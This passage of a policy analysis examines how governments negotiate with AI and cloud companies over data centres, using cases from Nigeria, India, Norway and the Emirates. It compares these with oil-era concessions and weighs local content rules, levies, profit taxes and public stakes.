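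The 12 per cent figure covers delays and trouble finding customers as well as cancellations, so it does not show how many projects failed. It probably understates the problems, because companies rarely publicise them and many of the projects were too new for problems to have appeared. Losing a customer can hurt a project even in a rich country. In October 2026, after several delays, Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of the first data centre that the British company Nscale planned in Britain (Røise 2026, *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*).

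### The burden on poorer countries

Medine calls data localisation a "tax" on the poor. A bank that uses a foreign cloud pays for more computing at busy times and less at night. If it has to own its servers, it must buy enough for the busiest moment and leave many idle the rest of the time. A rule that requires a local copy can cost even more, because the bank may pay for both the cloud and its own servers.

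Market size matters because part of the cost is fixed. Suppose a payments company needs a local facility that costs 2 million dollars a year however many people use it. That is 20 cents per customer if the company has 10 million customers, but 10 dollars per customer if it has 200,000, and it may then decide not to serve the country.

TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa with many low-income customers, spends about 4 dollars to sign up each customer through a kiosk, or about 60 cents online. An extra cost of a few dollars per customer would matter a great deal to a bank with such thin margins.

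Medine does not estimate what localisation costs the poor, and one of the three organisations interviewed for the paper has an interest in the outcome because it sells cloud services. In one simulation that Medine cites, a localisation law cuts Bangladesh's GDP by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. Kässi and Lehdonvirta give firmer support for part of the argument. They found practically no new data centres in poorer countries after the laws changed, so companies there had to comply with laws that brought almost no investment.

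Local computing is not always more expensive, however. According to the news site Rest of World, demand for local cloud services in Nigeria is growing partly because international providers charge so much. Several banks can share one commercial data centre and split its fixed costs. MTN, a South African telecoms group, has opened a data centre in Nigeria as part of a $235 million project, and offers a cloud service there to compete with American providers.

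### Nigeria and the American cloud companies

After asking Google, Microsoft and Amazon for about four years to open data centres, Nigeria demanded firm deadlines in April 2025. Its technology regulator told the companies it would grant no more waivers. Nigeria's oil law had also allowed waivers.

The government offered the companies a choice between building their own data centres and helping Nigerian operators upgrade theirs. The companies said the local sites did not meet their requirements. The regulator's head, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, complained that they had not explained what needed to improve, and said the government would "shut them and use our local providers" if they did not invest. Upgrading existing sites would have helped local firms learn, as long as the companies published the standards the sites had to meet.

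Rest of World reports each side's position but no completed data centre as a result. Microsoft pointed to smaller installations it already had in Nigeria and said it favoured regional rules that let data cross borders. The head of a Nigerian cloud company said foreign firms were cautious because enforcement and the rules on transferring data were uncertain. At the time of the report, South Africa was the only African country where all three companies had built data centres. It has good fibre connections and is the largest African market for most of them.

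Nigeria's threat to shut out a foreign cloud company is stronger if local providers can run the government's email and the banks' payments. Otherwise, shutting the company out would hurt Nigerian users first. Indonesia could ban the iPhone 16 more easily because its citizens could buy other phones.

### India's reseller condition

In the budget speech of 1 February 2026, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed exempting foreign companies from tax until 2047 on cloud services that they sell to customers around the world from data centres in India. To qualify, a company must serve its Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The aim is to attract data centres that export computing while keeping sales to Indians taxable.

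The reseller's tax depends on its margin. Suppose Indian customers spend 100 million dollars on a foreign company's cloud. The reseller buys the service for 95 million, spends 2 million on staff and an office, and makes a profit of 3 million. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, India receives 750,000 dollars. If the reseller is independent and has a margin of 20 million with the same expenses, India receives 4.5 million in tax, and the rest of the margin also stays in the country. The speech did not say that the reseller had to have Indian owners, so a subsidiary of the foreign company may be enough. The parent could then set the price between them, subject to India's rules on dealings between related companies.

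The speech set out a separate rule for data centres that belong to the same group as the cloud company, under which tax officials would accept a profit equal to 15 per cent of the data centre's costs. A data centre with costs of 100 million dollars would have a taxable profit of 15 million and pay about 3.75 million in tax. This tax is more certain than the reseller's because it does not depend on the price of the cloud service.

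Unlike Brazil's data centre law, India's concession reserves no computing for local users, so an Indian start-up gains only if more data centres make computing cheaper or faster in India.

### Royalties on AI training

Conditions on data centres can miss AI companies that serve Indians from abroad. India has also considered charging AI companies for the material they train their models on. In December 2025 a working paper from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence. AI companies would not need permission to train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, but they would have to pay royalties once they earned money from the model. A central body would collect the royalties and distribute them to writers, artists and other rights holders.

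The paper was a proposal for public comment, and the government would need to change the law to carry it out. India's main technology industry association, Nasscom, opposed the compulsory licence.

The proposal resembles Chile's lithium royalty more than Chile's unsuccessful attempt to attract battery factories, because it would raise money without depending on a local industry. The amount would depend on which revenue the government counts. At a rate of 1 per cent, a company that earned 10 billion dollars worldwide and 200 million in India would owe 100 million if the royalty applied to its worldwide revenue, but only 2 million if it applied to its Indian revenue. A royalty on worldwide revenue would also give the company a stronger reason to leave the Indian market, especially if other countries copied it. India would also have to work out what part of a large company's revenue comes from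 AI.

### OpenAI in Norway and the United Arab Emirates

Some governments have sought agreements with AI companies instead of imposing rules. In 2025 OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries, with plans for data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. OpenAI calls these projects Stargate.

The Emirates' agreement, announced in May 2025, provided for a 1,000-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI also promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the country. Under a related agreement with Washington, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Local content requirements do not normally oblige the host to invest in the company's home country.

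The Norwegian project is near Narvik, in the far north. OpenAI announced it in July 2025 with Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group whose shipyards had pressed for the 1972 preference for Norwegian oil suppliers. The companies planned an initial 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the partners "will also work to provide priority access to Norway's AI ecosystem". Start-ups and researchers would benefit, and users elsewhere in northern Europe could have any remaining capacity. The statement does not specify an amount of computing, a price or a starting date. "Will work to" is close to the "best efforts" wording that has achieved little in mining. A Norwegian researcher refused computing time could not rely on this statement as a battery maker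 could rely on the pricing formula in Chile's lithium contracts.

The people of Narvik had little chance to ask for firmer terms. Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) reports that the town called its councillors to an extraordinary meeting and told them only that it concerned an industrial project. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back all the papers afterwards, much as American officials have done in talks with data centre developers.

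By late 2026 the main visible result was construction. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that the Norwegian builder Hent has contracts for three buildings with a total capacity of 100 megawatts, less than half of the original plan, and expects to finish in 2027. Teige (2026), in *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI*, reported on 23 November that one of Nvidia's partners in northern Norway was still preparing to install tens of thousands of chips, so Norwegian start-ups were probably not yet benefiting much from the promise of priority access.

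It is also unclear which company would have to keep the promise. Klassekampen described the site in November 2025 as Microsoft's venture, while Fenstad named OpenAI as the customer in September 2026. If Microsoft rents some of the computing capacity, OpenAI's statement does not oblige Microsoft to share that part with Norwegians.

The site has created some local business without a quota. Hent won the construction contract, and Nscale set up a joint company with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the site, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. The head of Hent's parent company said the project would bring jobs and transfer skills to suppliers around Narvik, but the company profits from the contract and gave no figures.

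Norway may still be able to ask for more. Nscale is in the queue at Statnett, the state-owned grid company, for a 1,000-megawatt connection at another site in northern Norway. The application could give the government the kind of leverage it once had over oil companies that wanted further licences. European trade rules would make it hard to reserve computing capacity for Norwegian firms, but the government could probably ask for a fixed amount of it for public research.

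### What local people learn

Many agreements with AI companies include training. Yew and colleagues give several examples, drawn largely from the companies' own publicity.

| Country | Company | Training offered |
|---|---|---|
| India | Nvidia | Has trained more than 100,000 AI developers, and supports over 2,000 start-ups |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia | Teaches government and university scientists to develop and run models |
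| Estonia | OpenAI | Offers a version of ChatGPT for education |
| El Salvador | xAI | Brings its Grok chatbot into state schools |

These figures count the people taught, not what they could do afterwards. A useful test is what a trainee could still do if the supplier left. A pupil who has learned to use one chatbot can soon switch to another, but could have learned most of this without an agreement. A developer who can program Nvidia's chips has a valuable skill, though part of it works only with Nvidia's products. The Saudi scientists may gain the most, because the skill of adapting a model to local data also applies to other companies' models.

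Suppliers often have a commercial reason to train people anyway. For example, a chip company might spend 50 dollars on training each of 100,000 developers, or 5 million dollars in total. If one in 20 of them then spent 2,000 dollars a year on its products, the company would gain 10 million dollars in yearly sales. A government that gives up land, power or tax revenue in return for this training may be getting something the company would have offered free.

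Governments have accepted weak forms of technology transfer before, such as Apple's academies for app developers in Indonesia. Norway's oil licences, by contrast, led companies to pay for research at Norwegian institutes.

The benefits of training in a supplier's products could still spread. Indian developers who learn on Nvidia's chips can start companies, teach others or move to employers that use different equipment. To find out whether this happens, a government would have to follow trainees for several years and compare them with similar people who did not take the courses. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring technology transfer, but none of the four programmes' figures do this.

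They also take a warning from the oil industry. From the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership and control, but some could not use it because they lacked people able to examine what the companies were doing. Similarly, a country that obtains a share of an AI data centre's computing needs engineers who can check how much the site produces and who uses it, which a course in using the company's chatbot does not teach.

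## How a data centre differs from an oil field in a negotiation

A government that bargains over an oil field controls a deposit that the company cannot move or find elsewhere. For a data centre, it offers power, land and customers, which other countries have too. The most expensive equipment in a data centre also goes out of date within a few years.

### How the bargain shifts in oil

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before it invests, a company can choose among several countries and often has skills the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has drilled its wells, it can't leave without losing them. If the field then earns more than anyone expected, the original terms look too generous.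 Meanwhile, local people learn the business, so the state has less to fear if the company leaves. The state then asks for higher taxes or a share of the project, or seizes it, as many governments did in the early 1970s.

Even in oil and mining, some companies resisted. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Its rival Anaconda had no allies there and got nothing. Oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program of 1980 by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling new investment and enlisting the American government.

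The pattern is much weaker in manufacturing. Stephen Kobrin found in a 1987 study that foreign manufacturers mostly kept their bargaining power, particularly in high technology, where the host country wanted a continuing supply of new products. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign car makers when they first wanted to enter its market. The car makers gained bargaining power as local firms came to depend on them.

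### What each side brings

Data centres go where there is reliable electricity, good fibre connections, available land, predictable rules and strong local demand, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. The company brings the chips, the software and the AI models, which few others can supply.

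How easily the company can go elsewhere depends on what the site is for. A company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, often works best near them. A country with many customers therefore has some bargaining power over inference sites, much as Mexico had over the car makers.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the model, a site in the United States is worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life. Opening a year late costs the owner $543 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubles and $338 million if the state withdraws its usual tax breaks. The time from approval to first operation ranges from 22 months in the United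 Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany.

The Emirates come first in the ranking, but a site there is worth only 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States. If the Emirates demanded more than about $350 million over the site's life, the owner would do better in the United States. An oil state can claim most of the resource rent because the oil is in its ground. A data centre can also earn more than a normal return, but most of the excess comes from scarce chips and good models, which the company can take to another country. The host's advantage can also disappear. The Emirates fall to sixth in a scenario where war delays Gulf projects by a year and raises their costs.

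Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that many of their assumptions are open to dispute, so the order of the factors is more reliable than the exact sums. If speed does matter most, a government's position is the reverse of the one Vernon described. It has the most to offer before it connects the site to the grid, because the connection is its best concession.

### After construction

The state's bargaining power depends on what the owner of a site would lose by leaving. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes on servers and other computing equipment that lasts five years and $14 billion on everything else, which lasts 15. If both lose value at a steady rate, the owner would leave behind $44 billion of assets on opening day but only about $9 billion at the end of the fifth year. Installing new servers would raise that to about $39 billion. The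 state's position is therefore strongest just after the company installs new chips and weakens until it has to replace them.

Mines and data centres both need new investment. Freeport's need to invest at Grasberg tied it more closely to Indonesia, because the copper deposit could not be moved, whereas a data centre owner can put the next generation of chips in another country.

A data centre's closest equivalent to an oil deposit is its grid connection. A new connection can take up to seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An owner would be reluctant to give up a connected site there, even once the chips inside were worthless. The state can use this reluctance to ask for more when the company wants to expand or renew its permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and tax a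 company with money sunk in the country than one that serves it from another continent.

### Control from abroad

A state that takes over an oil field can keep producing oil if it finds people to run the wells. If it took over a data centre, it would get the building and the chips, but the AI company could withdraw its software or stop updating its models, which would soon fall behind. Yew and colleagues point out that cloud companies can already cut off customers, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its services.

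The company's home government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The US Commerce Department had told it to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use them, including foreigners living in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

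The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The withdrawal letter ended the need for a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The last term covers transfers within a foreign country, so the order would still have applied to models running in a local data centre. A data residency rule, which keeps customers' records in the country, could not have kept the models running.

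Washington also controls exports of the most advanced chips, which a host must replace as they wear out. Richardson and colleagues rank these controls as the strongest American lever over data centres abroad, followed by legal authority over the American companies that run many of them. Choosing a non-American operator weakens only the legal authority. Overusing the chip controls could weaken them too, because other countries would have more reason to develop substitutes.

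Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states can answer this by training their own leading models, since two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. They suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries, and keep open-weight models in reserve. A guarantee would have to come from the US government as well as the AI company, because the company could not have refused the June order. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot switch it off, but Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, which may bring different political difficulties.

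### What a local purchasing rule could reach

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $44 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article about research by the investment firm Bernstein, gives the shares of the cost that go to the main power and cooling equipment. Applying those shares to Epoch's total gives a rough breakdown.

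| Part of the cost | Share | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, chips and networking | 68% | 30.0 |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | 2.6 |
| Transformers | 5% | 2.2 |
| Backup power supplies | 4% | 1.8 |
| Cooling | 4% | 1.8 |
| Building, construction labour, land and other equipment | 13% | 5.6 |

A country with a strong electrical industry could aim for the bottom five rows, or 32 per cent. A country without one could reach at most the last row, and some of that is imported equipment. These shares may soon shrink. Bank of America, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the cost and expects this to rise to 84 per cent with Nvidia's next chips.

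They are smaller still over the life of the site. If the owner replaces the servers every five years at the same price, it spends $90 billion on them in 15 years and $14 billion on everything else. The last row of the table is then about 5 per cent of all equipment and construction spending. Much of that 5 per cent would also be spent locally without a rule, since developers usually hire builders and buy concrete nearby.

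A rule can do harm if it delays the project. On a 100-megawatt site the last row comes to about $560 million, so a cost premium of 20 per cent would add roughly $110 million. A three-month delay costs the owner $178 million in the Carnegie model. Buyers in North America already wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and a requirement to buy from one local factory could easily add three months.

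The largest local purchase is electricity. Based on figures from Epoch AI's model of yearly costs, a one-gigawatt site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million at American prices. That is nearly $9 billion over 15 years, more than the whole last row of the table.

### A levy, a profit tax or a public stake

A government could instead take money from the site directly, but how much it gets depends on where the company records its profit. When a bank in Nigeria pays for an AI service, the money may go to an American AI company, which pays a cloud company, which pays the subsidiary that owns the data centre. The data centre's host government can tax only the profit left in that subsidiary. It usually has no claim on the chip designer's profits, and most tax treaties stop it taxing the AI company's profits unless that company has a fixed place of business in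 the country.

The table compares the government's yearly income in two cases, in millions of dollars. In the first, the subsidiary sells all its computing to its parent for its costs plus 15 per cent, the margin India's finance minister proposed to accept. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion. In the second, the subsidiary sells to outside customers. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site has nearly $200 million of revenue a month when it opens, or about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt.

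| Measure | Sells to its parent at cost plus 15% | Sells at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 71 | 71 |
| Profit tax of 25% | 319 | 3,875 |
| Free 5% share of after-tax profit | 48 | 581 |

The market-price figures apply only to the first year or so, because customers pay less for computing as chips age. They also combine two models with different assumptions. But the gap between the columns is so wide that the price the parent pays its subsidiary matters far more than the tax rate. A government that wants a profit tax to work needs officials who can challenge that price, as Chile's did when they questioned what Albemarle charged for its lithium.

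The levy raises the same amount in both cases because it is charged on metered electricity. At one cent per kilowatt-hour it adds less than 1 per cent to the site's costs, and at 4.5 cents it would raise as much as the profit tax in the first column. It also brings in money from the first day, which a profit tax may not, especially where companies can deduct the full price of their chips at once, as American law allows. But a struggling site pays as much per kilowatt-hour as a very profitable one, and a country with slow permits and expensive power may not be able to charge that much.

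A public stake is worth having if the government gets it cheaply. Saving a company a year is worth about 5 per cent of a site's value in the Carnegie model, so a government that could do this might ask for a free 5 per cent stake and leave the company no worse off. Basis Point Insight's *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* similarly proposes that the public share in the returns wherever it takes on some of the risk. A government that pays the full price gains nothing at first, as at Grasberg. The government's dividends also depend on the same internal prices as the profit tax, so it would need a say over those prices.

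None of these measures reaches an AI company that serves the country from abroad. A tax on local sales can, and the royalty India has considered would work in much the same way. It would be due even from a company that makes no profit, which matters because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, most leading AI companies carry debts that few other industries would tolerate. Local customers would probably bear part of the sales tax through higher prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that countries could need such revenue more if AI replaces workers, because income would move from wages, which every country can tax, to companies that may be abroad. Most of the trade agreements that ban local content rules do not apply to taxes.

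### Taxing and spending instead of local content

Kolstad and Kinyondo (2017), in *Alternatives to local content requirements in resource-rich countries*, argue that a government should treat local content as public spending. Their starting point is that a company stays only if

(revenue − cheapest input cost − cost premium) × (1 − tax rate) ≥ the profit it needs to stay

The mine in the earlier example makes a profit of 600 million dollars if it imports its inputs. If the company needs 300 million to stay, the state can collect up to 300 million in tax. A local content rule that adds 100 million to the mine's costs lowers that maximum to 200 million. The treasury bore half of the extra cost in the earlier example because the tax rate stayed at 50 per cent, but a state that already taxes as much as the company will accept bears all of it.

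This applies more strongly to data centres, because a company that can build elsewhere will accept only slightly less profit than it could earn there. If the Emirates can charge a 100-megawatt site at most $350 million, an extra $110 million for local building work uses up almost a third of that.

Kolstad and Kinyondo would rather governments collected the tax and spent it on roads, schools, health or industries that employ more people and need less advanced technology. Even in Norway, oil suppliers employ only about 3.5 per cent of the workforce. Expectations elsewhere are much higher. In one Tanzanian poll, 17 per cent of people thought they would work in the petroleum industry. Kolstad and Kinyondo also warn of favouritism, and cite a study concluding that Angolan officials kept the local content rules unclear on purpose.

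Tax revenue is open to abuse too. Kolstad and Kinyondo acknowledge that oil money helped the presidents of Angola and Equatorial Guinea stay in power for decades, but they argue that a single group finds it harder to capture spending on schools or roads than a supply contract. This is plausible, though they do not measure it.

The main reply is that people need experience to run an oil field, and money alone does not provide it. Norwegians gained that experience by working beside Mobil's engineers and then taking over from them, which no budget could have bought without the licence terms. Yew and colleagues report that several Middle Eastern states nationalised their oil but still depended on foreign experts, because local staff had learned mainly to operate particular suppliers' machines. The foreign companies had run training schemes there, but to make workers more productive, not to prepare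 them to take charge. The reply therefore supports conditions like Norway's, which put local people in responsible posts, but gives little support to a purchasing quota.

It is also weaker for AI, because most people will learn by using the technology, which doesn't require a data centre nearby. The World Bank calls computing "highly tradable across borders", and Aykut and colleagues find that the gains depend on whether firms and public bodies adopt AI and have the skills for it. At the Carnegie model's price of $10 an hour, the $319 million of profit tax in the first column of the table would rent about 3,600 of Nvidia's GB200 chips around the clock for a year. A government could buy that computing wherever it was cheapest and give it to universities and start-ups.

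### Oil concessions and "sovereign AI"

Many governments nevertheless want the machines on their own soil, and companies sell them "sovereign AI", which Nvidia defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Yew and colleagues compare these offers with the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East in the first half of the twentieth century. The Iraq Petroleum Company had a national name, but British companies took much of the profit. In Iran, disputes over who controlled the oil turned into negotiations over complicated royalty formulas, which left the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in charge. Aramco, then an American company, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership, and Nvidia often uses the same word.

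The closest parallel with an oil field is the government's dependence on an outside company. Nvidia's guide to building a sovereign model relies heavily on Nvidia's own software, which requires a licence for commercial use that costs about $4,500 a year per chip. A government could own the building and the chips and still have to pay Nvidia every year.

Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy between oil and AI is imperfect. Oil companies came to obtain a resource that the host already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. Oil also exists only in certain places, while AI companies describe AI as something every country can grow. They argue, however, that an AI company may still take much from the host, including land, electricity, data and the work of people who label that data. Yew and colleagues want contracts to trace how companies use a country's data.

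For a negotiator these differences are more serious than Yew and colleagues suggest. Iran could stop the Anglo-Persian company from getting Iranian oil, but a country that refuses an AI company land or electricity usually only sends it to a neighbour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a group of countries would have something like the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, if together they hosted even a few per cent of the world's AI computing and could credibly threaten to switch it off. The threat would be real while chips and grid connections are scarce, because customers could not quickly replace the computing. But idle chips lose value every month, whereas an oil exporter that cuts production can still sell the oil later. The chips' owners could also put their next ones outside the group.
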